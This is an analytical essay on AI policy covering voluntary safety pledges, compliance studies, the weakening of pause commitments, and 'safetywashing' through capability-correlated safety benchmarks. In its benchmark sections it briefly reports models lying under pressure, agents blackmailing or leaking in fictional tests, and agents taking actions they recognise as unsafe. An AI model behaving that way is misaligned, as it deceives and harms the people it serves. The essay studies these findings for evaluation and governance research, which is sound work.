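On lawsuits, Amodei's position is in the right-hand column of the table. He wrote that complying with AI legislation shouldn't protect a company from liability, and he wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas. A developer that wanted a safe and exclusive market would have asked for the opposite on both points. The limit itself is less settled. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the government could cap the risk a company creates, for example at a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month, which compounds to about 11 percent a year. A cap on risk would let a careful newcomer advance faster than a careless leader, but it depends on subjective estimates, and the leaders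 would have the most staff to argue about them.

Open-weight models are the hardest case, because some would fail even a fair test. If a model could help somebody attack a power grid once its safeguards were removed, a government with the blocking power Amodei describes would have to stop its publication, but could let a closed competitor sell access under supervision. That decision might be right even though the closed developer would profit from it.

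## Do companies keep their voluntary safety commitments?

Until Congress passes something like the pacing law Amodei wants, a slowdown depends on developers keeping promises that no law enforces. They have made many since 2023, to two American presidents, to governments at an international summit and in their own policies. The best-known developers have done much of the testing and reporting they promised. But several have weakened the promise that would have been hardest to keep, which was to stop work on a model they couldn't make safe.

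### What they promised

The Biden administration obtained the first set of voluntary commitments in July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to the eight listed in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to have people attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect model weights from theft, reward outsiders who reported flaws, and label AI-generated sound and images. They also promised to publish what their models could and couldn't do, study harms to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

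Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the July version of the commitments covered only models more powerful than any already released. A company could sign it, keep selling its existing chatbot and have no obligations under it until it built a model more powerful than GPT-4. In September the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the signatory's own best model.

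The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were stricter, although each company chose its own risk thresholds. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the first 16 organisations to agree to them, including xAI, Mistral of France and Zhipu of China. Each would publish a safety framework setting out the thresholds at which it considered a risk intolerable. Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* gives the deadline for the thresholds as the next summit, in France in early 2025. If a company couldn't keep a risk below its threshold, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*.

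A frontier safety framework is a developer's own set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities. It typically names a capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company needs before going further with a model that has it. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023. Wildeford reports in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and G42 of the United Arab Emirates were all releasing one around the time of the French summit. The Seoul deadline therefore seems to have had some effect.

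On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and a committee of independent directors makes sure that problems get fixed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method.

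The accord had no deadlines at first either. The signatories agreed on some at a meeting with officials on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They are to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by the end of January 2027. The board committees "will aim to" meet by then.

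| Pledge | Main promise | Promise to stop? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | Test models, protect them from theft, report on them | No | Nobody |
| Seoul, 2024 | Publish a framework with risk thresholds | Yes, if safeguards can't keep a risk below the company's own threshold | Mostly the company |
| Companies' own frameworks, since 2023 | Match safeguards to dangerous capabilities | In some, with growing exceptions | Mostly the company |
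| White House accord, 2026 | Monitor models and fix what goes wrong | No | An auditor that the company hires |

### Thirty yes-or-no questions

Wang and colleagues studied whether the signatories had kept the 2023 commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the original text, and scored each of the 16 companies one or zero on every indicator. A company got a one only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 363 of them. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

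The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI did best with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where companies averaged 17 percent and 11 of the 16, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. (One passage of the paper gives 22.9 percent, but the companies' scores fit the lower figure.)

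The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for large developers, scored 74 percent on average, while the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. The leading developers' scores count against the view that they signed for show and then did nothing. But the gap partly reflects who the commitments were written for. Some signatories develop hardly any models of their own, so they had few model weights to protect. Others got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images because they made no models that produce either.

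Small differences between companies' scores mean little. OpenAI beat Anthropic by one indicator, or 3.3 percentage points, but the two scorers had initially disagreed about seven indicators per company. The gap between OpenAI and Apple is large enough to be meaningful.

Disclosure is also an imperfect measure of conduct. Only one of the eight commitments was about publishing information, so a company could keep the other seven without telling anyone. Companies also have a good reason not to describe in detail how they protect model weights, since this would help a thief. A zero therefore means that the researchers found no adequate evidence of compliance, not that they found a broken promise. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but they argue that companies could disclose more than they do without compromising security, because at least one company satisfied each of the security indicators.

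A company can also score too high, because it can publish an excellent policy and ignore it. Where a commitment was vaguely worded, the researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company was also doing something counterproductive. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. All 16 companies got the point for reporting what their models can do, which they would have done anyway to sell the models.

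Critics accuse companies of using pledges to protect their reputations while carrying on as before. To test that accusation, we would need to know what the companies would have done without the pledges, and the last example shows that this information is missing. The White House set up no way to monitor the commitments, and Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories publish a report after six months explaining what they changed.

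### Grades from an advocacy group

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training, publishes a broader assessment, the *AI Safety Index*, twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Alibaba got a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. In the category for preventing catastrophe, no company got more than a D+.

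Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the reviewers are prominent advocates of stronger measures against AI risk. One of them, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, the SB 53 sponsor that OpenAI subpoenaed, though OpenAI still ranked second. Four companies didn't answer the institute's survey, including all three that failed, so some of the difference between companies may be due to missing information. Mistral objected that the method penalises open-weight developers, whose customers add their own safeguards.

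The reviewers also grade companies against what they think the companies should do, which is often more than the companies promised. DeepSeek, for example, wasn't among the 16 organisations at Seoul, so its F doesn't mean it broke a commitment made there. And Anthropic received the best grade for its safety framework a few months after removing the framework's most important promise.

The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to certain danger thresholds. Some had made the pledge depend on what their competitors did. This finding is more useful here because anyone can check it by comparing old and new versions of the companies' policies.

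### "Only if the others do"

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. In May 2025 the policy led Anthropic to use stronger security and filters when it released Claude Opus 4, because the company couldn't rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons.

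Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Its main reason was that if it paused while less careful developers continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It added that governments had been slow to act, and that one company might be unable to implement some of the safeguards for more capable models alone. It promised instead to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a roadmap for making them safer. The Future of Life Institute recommends that Anthropic reverse the change.

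OpenAI added its own exception when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has actually changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI reasoned that a rival's reckless release would already have raised the risk to everyone and limited how much OpenAI's own precautions could reduce it.

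Both reasons make sense for a single company. If a terrorist can get help with a weapon from somebody else's model, a filter on ChatGPT won't stop them. But the reasons are much weaker if every developer relies on them. Suppose four companies each promise to pause only when they have a significant lead. If they are close together, none has such a lead and none has to pause, however dangerous their models are. Amodei thinks American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so this could easily be the normal situation.

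OpenAI's clause creates a different problem, because one careless release would allow every developer with a similar clause to relax its safeguards. They would still have to be more careful than the company that went first, but its release would influence how careful they needed to be. An agreement that binds everyone would solve both problems, which is one of the better arguments for Amodei's plan. The need for such an agreement was also a reason not to trust the original pledges, since competition between AI companies was well known in 2023. Anyone who joined or supported Anthropic because it promised to pause had reason to think that the promise didn't depend on OpenAI.

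A company can still pause without having promised to, as Anthropic did when it delayed its next model's main training run. But Anthropic chose when to pause and for how long, and it would not have broken a promise by going ahead.

### Do pledges take the place of laws?

The more serious accusation is that companies make pledges in order to avoid regulation, because legislators have less reason to regulate a problem they think the companies have dealt with. OpenAI did cite its White House commitments when it argued against California's SB 1047, but Governor Newsom gave other reasons for his veto.

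The Trump administration is a stronger example of a government preferring pledges to law. In June 2026 the president signed an order setting up a voluntary review of frontier models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google called the order an important step, Fortune reports. In September Trump announced that top tech firms had signed an accord on AI development, and told reporters that the companies "understand that they have to self-police" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took the accord to mean that the United States would stick to self-regulation.

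However, the order of events suggests that the pledges didn't cause this reluctance. Trump revoked Biden's mandatory reporting rules on his first day back in office, 20 months before the accord. An administration that already disliked regulation asked for promises instead, and the companies were happy to make them. The accord might still prevent a law later if members of Congress use it as a reason to vote against one, though the signatories themselves wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

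In other cases, laws did follow. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the 2023 commitments as a "bridge to government action", and the companies had agreed to honour them until regulation covered the same subjects. A few weeks later, Biden's executive order made some of the testing and information-sharing compulsory, but the requirement lasted only 15 months. The safety frameworks promised at Seoul have fared better, as California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one and the EU's code of practice expects one from its signatories. Auditing may be next. According to Lau and colleagues, the version of the FRONTIER Act that Trahan is redrafting would require audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

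Wildeford considers this a normal way to make good rules. Airlines adopted safety practices through their own associations before the government turned them into regulations, and by then there was evidence that the practices worked. He also raises the main objection, that aviation had decades to do this and AI may not. Learning from accidents, as engineers do when a dam collapses, doesn't work if nobody survives.

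Pledges can gain some legal force without a new law. When a court decides whether a company was negligent, it often considers what similar companies do, so a widely kept commitment can become the standard of reasonable care. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), warns that commitments like those in the accord may shape expectations even for companies that never signed. When leading developers weaken their commitments together, they may also lower the standard a court would apply to them.

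Only the less demanding half of the pledges has become law. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act cover publishing and reporting. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would also have banned unreasonably risky releases, which is the closest equivalent to the promise to stop, but that ban never became law. Pledges have therefore prepared the way for laws more often than they have blocked them, but only for laws that require roughly what developers already did.

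Turning pledges into law can also weaken them. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, so the state can fine it for breaking any ambitious promise it makes there. A cautious lawyer would advise the company to promise less. The law took effect in January 2026, and Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause the following month. Anthropic gave other reasons, and OpenAI had added its exception before the law existed, so SB 53 can't fully explain the retreat. But the Future of Life Institute found that companies were publishing fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, and that these sometimes lacked measurable thresholds and clear rules about who decides. That is what we would expect if lawyers were helping to write them. Legislators could avoid the problem by specifying the minimum a framework must contain.

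Voluntary schemes can also give an advantage to the companies that help design them. In August 2026 the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large companies to clarify how it would treat frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller labs were unhappy about the secrecy. A start-up can't prepare for requirements it hasn't been allowed to read, so a private rulebook could work as a small regulatory moat even if none of its rules are binding.

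### Broken, revised or too vague to break

A company can break a promise, change it, or word it so loosely that nobody could show it was broken. Distinguishing these cases is more useful than calling every disappointing pledge "safety-washing," as critics often do.

The clearest broken promise is Z.ai's. It agreed at Seoul to publish a safety framework by early 2025, and in June 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that it still had none. The commitment was specific and had a deadline, so Z.ai can't blame ambiguity. But breaking it isn't necessarily safety-washing, which would require Z.ai to keep presenting itself as safer because of the promise. Without a framework, it has little to show anyone in support of that claim.

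xAI comes closer to safety-washing, although it did publish a framework. The institute's reviewers found no procedure connecting a dangerous test result to the decision to release a model. If they are right, the thresholds don't restrict the company at all, yet the document makes it look as if they do. A customer who checked which Seoul signatories had published a framework would have put xAI ahead of Z.ai for having done something that may have had no effect on safety.

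Revised promises are more common. In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract, Google publicly promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It withdrew the promise in early 2025, and Wildeford reports that it cited competition and a complicated geopolitical situation. A company that openly withdraws a promise has stopped claiming credit for it, so the revision isn't safety-washing. The earlier publicity might have been safety-washing if the company never intended to keep the promise once it became a disadvantage.

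Two pieces of evidence help show whether Anthropic's old pledge was safety-washing. While the pledge was in force, Anthropic spent money on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 that its competitors could have saved. The timing of the withdrawal looks worse, because the pledge was about to become expensive to keep. Anthropic had admitted that it might not be able to provide the next set of safeguards alone, in which case the old policy would have required it to stop. This timing fits the cover charge explanation, but a sincere company might also withdraw a pledge on finding that it had promised too much, and the public record can't distinguish the two. The label "safety-washing" is therefore too strong, but people would be unwise to rely on a similar pledge in future, from Anthropic or anybody else.

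Vague promises are the most useful kind for safety-washing because they improve a company's reputation at no risk. In 2023 the companies committed themselves "generally to empowering trust and safety teams". Wang and colleagues had to invent their own test of whether a company had done this, and only Google and Inflection passed. OpenAI, which had the highest overall score, failed the test, but nobody could prove that it had broken its word. The White House shares the blame for accepting such wording. Signing a vague promise isn't safety-washing in itself, but it becomes so when a company has done little to carry out the promise and still offers it as a reason to trust its products or reject a law. By this standard OpenAI's letter against SB 1047 was a mild case at most. The company could document 25 of the 30 things it had promised, but none of them made it answerable for a catastrophe,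 as the bill would have.

The day after the September 2026 AI accord was signed, before any of the December deadlines had been set, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that it "should give people more confidence" in the technology, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The accord is precise in some parts and vague in others. By February 2027 outsiders should be able to find out whether each company has hired an auditor and its board committee has met. They won't know what the auditor examined, or what happened to the problems it found, unless the company decides to publish that too.

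## Can safety research serve as cover?

The auditors that AI companies have promised to hire will need tests to run, and most of those tests come from safety researchers. A typical test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks used to compare models by score. When a new model scores higher on a safety benchmark, its developer can claim to have made AI safer. That claim is misleading if the model would have scored higher anyway because it is larger and more capable. Developers can also argue that lawmakers should wait until the tests are better.

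### When a safety test mostly measures ability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) developed a way to find benchmarks that leave room for misleading claims. They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, such as school mathematics, common sense and medical questions. They rescaled each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then calculated the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. A model's capability score is its total on that combination. This score accounted for 70.8 percent of the variation in the benchmark results, so a model that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others.

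The last step was to rank the models by capability score and again by score on a safety benchmark, then measure how well the two rankings agreed. The measure, Spearman's correlation, is 100 percent if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −100 percent if one is the reverse of the other.

The table shows the calculation for five imaginary models and two capability benchmarks. Higher safety scores are better.

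| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Capability score | Truthfulness | Resistance to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 20 | −1.5 | 35 | 75 |
| B | 40 | 30 | −0.5 | 40 | 60 |
| C | 50 | 10 | −1.0 | 50 | 55 |
| D | 60 | 40 | 1.0 | 55 | 80 |
| E | 70 | 50 | 2.0 | 75 | 70 |

With only two benchmarks that tend to rise together, the first principal component gives them equal weight, and the capability score is the sum of the two rescaled scores divided by √2. Model A is 20 points below average in knowledge and 10 below in mathematics. The standard deviation of both is 14.1, so its rescaled scores are −1.41 and −0.71, and its capability score is −1.5. Spearman's formula for *n* models is:

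correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ [*n* × (*n*² − 1)]

The truthfulness ranking differs from the capability ranking only in the order of B and C, so the squared differences in rank add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90 percent. For jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards), the squared differences add up to 16 and the correlation is 20 percent.

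Suppose a developer replaces model D with model E, and the truthfulness score rises from 55 to 75. The developer can announce a large improvement in safety without having done any safety work. It couldn't announce an improvement on jailbreaks, because that score falls from 80 to 70.

These are some of the results that Ren and colleagues reported for real chat models:

| What the benchmark is supposed to measure | Correlation with capability |
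|---|---|
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench 78.7%, Chatbot Arena 62.1% |
| Knowledge of ethics | ETHICS 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA 81.2% |
| Questions for research on supervising AI that knows more than its supervisors | GPQA 77.7%, QuALITY 88.8% |
| Social bias | CrowS-Pairs 28.5%, Discrim-Eval 33.2%, BBQ Ambiguous −37.3% |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | −28.4% to −42.8%, depending on the attack |
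| Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | MACHIAVELLI −49.9% |
| Not flattering the user's opinions | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | WMDP −81.1% to −87.5% |

Correlations below 40 percent counted as low. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average, so MT-Bench was at least as closely tied to general ability as a typical capability benchmark. This isn't very surprising, because in MT-Bench a language model grades the answers in a conversation, in Chatbot Arena people vote for the better of two anonymous replies, and clever answers tend to do well in both. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability.

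The negative results are more worrying for safety but less useful for safetywashing. More capable models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, so a developer can't improve that score just by building a bigger model. (The weapons result follows almost by definition, since a model loses points for knowing more about dangerous biology, chemistry and hacking.)

The choice of formula can decide whether a test measures safety or ability. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70 percent of the time when it reports 70 percent confidence. A model that always reports 60 percent confidence and is right 60 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that always reports 90 percent and is right 90 percent of the time. But the Brier score, a popular measure on which lower is better, adds a term for accuracy to the calibration error. That term is 0.6 ×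 0.4 = 0.24 for the first model and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the second, so the second seems far better calibrated when it is only more accurate. Among chat models, performance on the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1 percent for a measure that leaves out the extra term.

Ren and colleagues also give an example from a large developer. The bias benchmark BBQ contains ambiguous questions, which test whether a model falls back on stereotypes, and clear versions of the same questions, which the benchmark's creators presented as a comparison. Google DeepMind reported scores on the clear versions as a safety result for its Gemma models, although those scores had a 76.8 percent correlation with capability. That could easily have been a mistake, but it made the models look safer because they were good at reading.

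### What a high correlation proves

If a benchmark correlates strongly with capability, a higher score on it can't show that a developer made separate progress on safety. The property it measures may still matter a great deal. A hospital, for example, wants a truthful model whether the truthfulness came from safety research or from more computing power. The correlation also doesn't show that anyone was insincere, because Ren and colleagues found that even careful arguments were a poor guide to which benchmarks would track capability. They suggest that public relations and the pursuit of grants encourage safetywashing, which is plausible, but they didn't measure motives.

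A benchmark that can't usefully compare different models may still work for comparing two versions of the same model. If a new training method raises a model's truthfulness score and leaves its other abilities unchanged, the method has improved truthfulness rather than general ability. Ren and colleagues accept this but doubt that researchers will keep to such comparisons. In earlier work on robustness to corrupted images, researchers proposed measures that controlled for ability, but later papers gradually stopped using them.

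A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since one that scored models at random would have a low correlation too. The sample also limits how far the results apply. All 26 models had open weights, and eight were different sizes of Qwen 1.5. The weakest had half a billion parameters and the strongest more than a hundred billion. Over such a wide range, larger models will do better on almost any test that requires careful reading. Among frontier models of similar ability, differences in score could depend more on safety work.

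The researchers had a stake in the answer too. Most of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, and some had helped build WMDP, MACHIAVELLI and the jailbreak tests, which came out well. But Dan Hendrycks, who had the idea for the paper, was also the lead author of ETHICS, which came out badly.

### Newer benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Later tests separate safety from ability better. TruthfulQA mostly measures whether a model knows the right answer, but a model can know the answer and still lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests for lying by pressuring models to contradict what they otherwise state. Accuracy had an 87.3 percent correlation with training compute, but more compute didn't stop models from lying, and none of the leading models tested was explicitly honest in more than 46 percent of cases. A developer would therefore be wrong to present rising accuracy as progress on honesty.

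*PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models choose dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 10 percent between safety and ratings on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). The paper used those ratings to measure capability, though researchers had often treated them as a measure of alignment.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to updating the 2024 study, although it is not a strict replication. It tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four safety benchmarks for AI agents (models that use tools and act on their own). Its capability measure combined only two tests of knowledge, one of which, GPQA, was a "safety" benchmark in the earlier study. This measure had a correlation of 60 percent with success at ordinary customer-service tasks, −44 percent with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and 8 percent with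 resistance to jailbreaks. In larger samples, the correlation for blackmail and leaks shrank to −16 percent (40 models) and the one for jailbreaks rose to 34 percent (41 models). Both changes could be due to chance, but none of these safety results suggests that a more capable model will simply be safer.

So developers would find it harder to safetywash with these newer tests just by training a bigger model, but they could still choose the benchmark on which their model did best. Among the 18 models that completed three of the tests, OpenAI's o3-mini was best at recognising harmless behaviour, its GPT-4.1-nano was best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in data, and Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B was best at not completing harmful tasks. Their developers could have advertised each one as the safest model. Llama's result may partly reflect incompetence, because that test counts a failed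 attempt to do harm as safe. Llama also mistook 96 percent of the harmless records for unsafe ones.

Some researchers find that capability and safety are related. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes preliminary reports that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. It also describes agents that recognise an unsafe action and take it anyway, which a test of knowledge would miss. The benchmarks' creators reported these patterns, and the survey did not check them independently.

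### Safety tools as arguments against law

Even an excellent benchmark can help a company avoid regulation. In a 2003 article about how programmers designed file-sharing software to get around copyright law, the legal scholar Tim Wu distinguished tools that help a company avoid an existing law from efforts to change the law. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) applies both ideas to technology that companies present as protective.

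In one example of avoidance, Google told the European Commission in 2021 that privacy tools preventing it from seeing training data would also make it hard to show compliance with the draft AI Act's rules on datasets. The tools could protect people's privacy and still leave a regulator with nothing to inspect.

Safety research plays a part in efforts to change the law. Google told the EU that open-source software was critical to innovation and should be exempt from the AI Act, and the final Act exempted much of it. Alignment techniques can have a subtler effect. In Constitutional AI, a method developed at Anthropic, AI systems judge other AI systems' answers against a written set of principles. A European Parliament document said the method "ensures" that the AI follows its rules, but a training method can't guarantee that. Yew and Judge worry that officials who believe the document's claim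 will see less need for human oversight, and that automated checks will make it harder to decide who is liable when something goes wrong.

Their main example is evaluation, which means testing models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Companies describe their evaluations as rigorous in their frontier safety frameworks, but describe the same science as "nascent" when governments propose rules. OpenAI did so in a 2023 comment that urged the government to help the science mature, and in its 2024 response to SB 1047, Anthropic called the science's immaturity "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". More research then makes the voluntary system look more respectable, while legislation can be put off until still more research is done.

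Yew and Judge avoid claiming that the technologies don't work, which weakens their case as evidence of regulatory capture, because capture requires harm to the public. They show that companies made convenient arguments and that Google got the open-source exemption it asked for. But many people outside Google also wanted that exemption, and a quotation alone doesn't show that an argument about immature science changed a law.

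### Was the science really too young?

The companies were right that evaluation science was immature, though they had an obvious interest in saying so. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81 percent tested only for risks that researchers had already defined, and 79 percent relied on simple pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished between more and less severe harms, and just 14 of those gave a principled reason for the distinction.

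A pass rate is also a poor measure of how often harm would occur. Yu and colleagues suggest estimating this by multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8 percent of test requests about self-harm and 84.8 percent of those for sexual content. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, 0.05 percent of requests were about self-harm and 5.93 percent were for sexual content. By their formula, the model would comply with a request about self-harm about once in 91,000 conversations, and with one for sexual content about once in 110. (The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't match its formula.) The second estimate is about 800 times the first, although the refusal rates differ by 13 percentage points. These estimates don't account for how much damage each kind of failure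 does.

A law requiring a minimum score on a safety test could pass a useless program and fail better models. In R-Judge, one of the tests in the audit by Wang and colleagues, a model reads 571 records of what AI agents did and decides whether each was safe. The official score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Because 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record and is right 52.7 percent of the time, so it scores 2 × 0.527 × 1 ÷ (0.527 + 1) = 0.69. Five of the 21 real models scored between 0.30 and 0.57, although they could tell safe from unsafe to some extent. A legal pass mark of 0.65 would have failed those five models and passed the program that always answers "unsafe".

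This supports Anthropic's actual warning, which was against *prescriptive* law, but it doesn't support leaving developers without any law. A government can require companies to publish their test methods, let outsiders examine them, report accidents and pay for the harm they cause, without writing any benchmark into a statute. Anthropic accepted much of this in its letters on SB 1047, including liability for catastrophes. So its argument that the science is immature was mostly a fair one about how to write the law. It would have been cover if Anthropic had used it to reject all binding duties.

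Testing can also reveal danger before it can prove safety. If a tester gets a model to give real help with a biological weapon, that is alarming even if the science of testing is young. But if the tester fails, the model may be safe, or the tester may not have tried hard enough. A legislature can therefore require precautions after a bad test result long before anyone can certify a model as safe. Companies already tie precautions to test results in their own frameworks, and it's hard to see why a test good enough to trigger a company's precautions would be too immature for a regulator to use in the same way.

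The argument for waiting until safety tests are mature also needs an end date. OpenAI called the science nascent in 2023, and the 2026 reviews suggest that it still has serious faults. Lawmakers may end up waiting forever, because new models keep bringing new dangers to test for. Yew and Judge cite work by Stephen Casper and others that compares some demands for "evidence-based" AI policy with delaying tactics used over tobacco and climate change. Anyone making the argument honestly would say which evidence would be enough, or would accept a temporary rule in the meantime.

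### Telling evidence from promotion

Critics of the companies also need evaluations. SB 1047 would have depended on them, as the EU's code of practice does, and a government with the power to block a release would need grounds for using it. Without tests, officials would have to take a company's word that a model is safe or regulate by size alone. An inspector may later enforce a law using the same research that helps a company argue against one this year, so the important questions are who can check the results and what happens after a bad one.

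Outsiders should be able to repeat the test. Ren and colleagues left closed models such as GPT-4o out of their main analysis, partly because they couldn't obtain the probabilities models assign to possible answers, which some benchmarks need. Developers would lose little by giving trusted researchers that access. Repeating tests also protects against honest mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested seven models and found an apparent trade-off between recognising harmless behaviour and refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −64 percent. With 18 models, the correlation was 2 percent. A company that had published only the first result could have excused a model's poor safety score as an unavoidable trade-off.

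They published both figures, although the second undid their own early finding, and a company's results deserve more trust if it does the same. Publishing every test it planned, including those its model failed, would also stop it from picking the benchmark on which it looks best. The results of government tests may also go unpublished. Yew and Judge cite 2025 reporting that Britain's AI safety institute often kept its results private, along with whether companies had acted on them, for security and commercial reasons. Deepak P objects that the American executive order of 2023 had developers share safety results with the government but not with the public. Some secrecy is necessary, since a full account of how a model helped with a pathogen could be dangerous. But a developer or an institute can usually disclose that a model failed, how serious the failure was and what the developer did next.

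The most convincing evidence that safety testing is more than cover is a decision that required some sacrifice from the company, such as Anthropic's stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 or OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Both companies had other reasons to be careful, but in each case the testing was connected to the decision. One uneventful release proves little, because a model that passes its tests needn't change anyone's plans. But if a company has tested many generations of models and can't point to a single delay, restriction or redesign that resulted, its evaluations probably help its reputation more than they improve safety.

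## Does safety work make the race look responsible?

A safety team can do honest work, and now and then delay a release, while its company makes AI more dangerous overall. That is the legitimation charge, and as an argument it has five steps:

1. Safety staff, partnerships with outside safety groups and their endorsements bring a developer skilled employees, the trust of customers and investors, and access to politicians.
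2. With these, the developer builds more capable models sooner than it otherwise would.
3. Its rivals speed up in response.
4. Faster progress raises the risk of catastrophe.
5. The safety work lowers that risk by less than the extra speed raises it.

All five have to be true, and the evidence gets thinner towards the end of the list.

A reputation for safety can help a company attract talent. According to InfoCom, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told the *Wall Street Journal* that he had left OpenAI for Anthropic earlier that year because of its reputation for making models safe. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous quantities of data, so the reputation brought Anthropic someone who made its models more capable. But a researcher who moves between rivals speeds up one and slows down the other. Safety reputations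 would speed up the industry as a whole if they attracted people who would otherwise have stayed out of it, and nobody has counted those people.

The evidence on trust comes largely from the companies. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports Dario Amodei's view that Anthropic's commercial success follows from its goal of building safe AI, because businesses want models they can understand and control. He may be right, but a chief executive has reason to say this whether or not it is true. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that the company's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. Anthropic's reputation for safety can't have grown nearly fourteenfold in a year, so most of that growth must have other causes.

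It is even more doubtful that safety work brings political access. Allies of the Trump administration have publicly attacked Anthropic for its safety advocacy, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company's prospectus lists the Pentagon among the risks to its business. Meta and xAI, which have much weaker safety records, signed the same White House accord as Anthropic. A reputation for safety probably improves a company's access to some governments and reduces its access to others.

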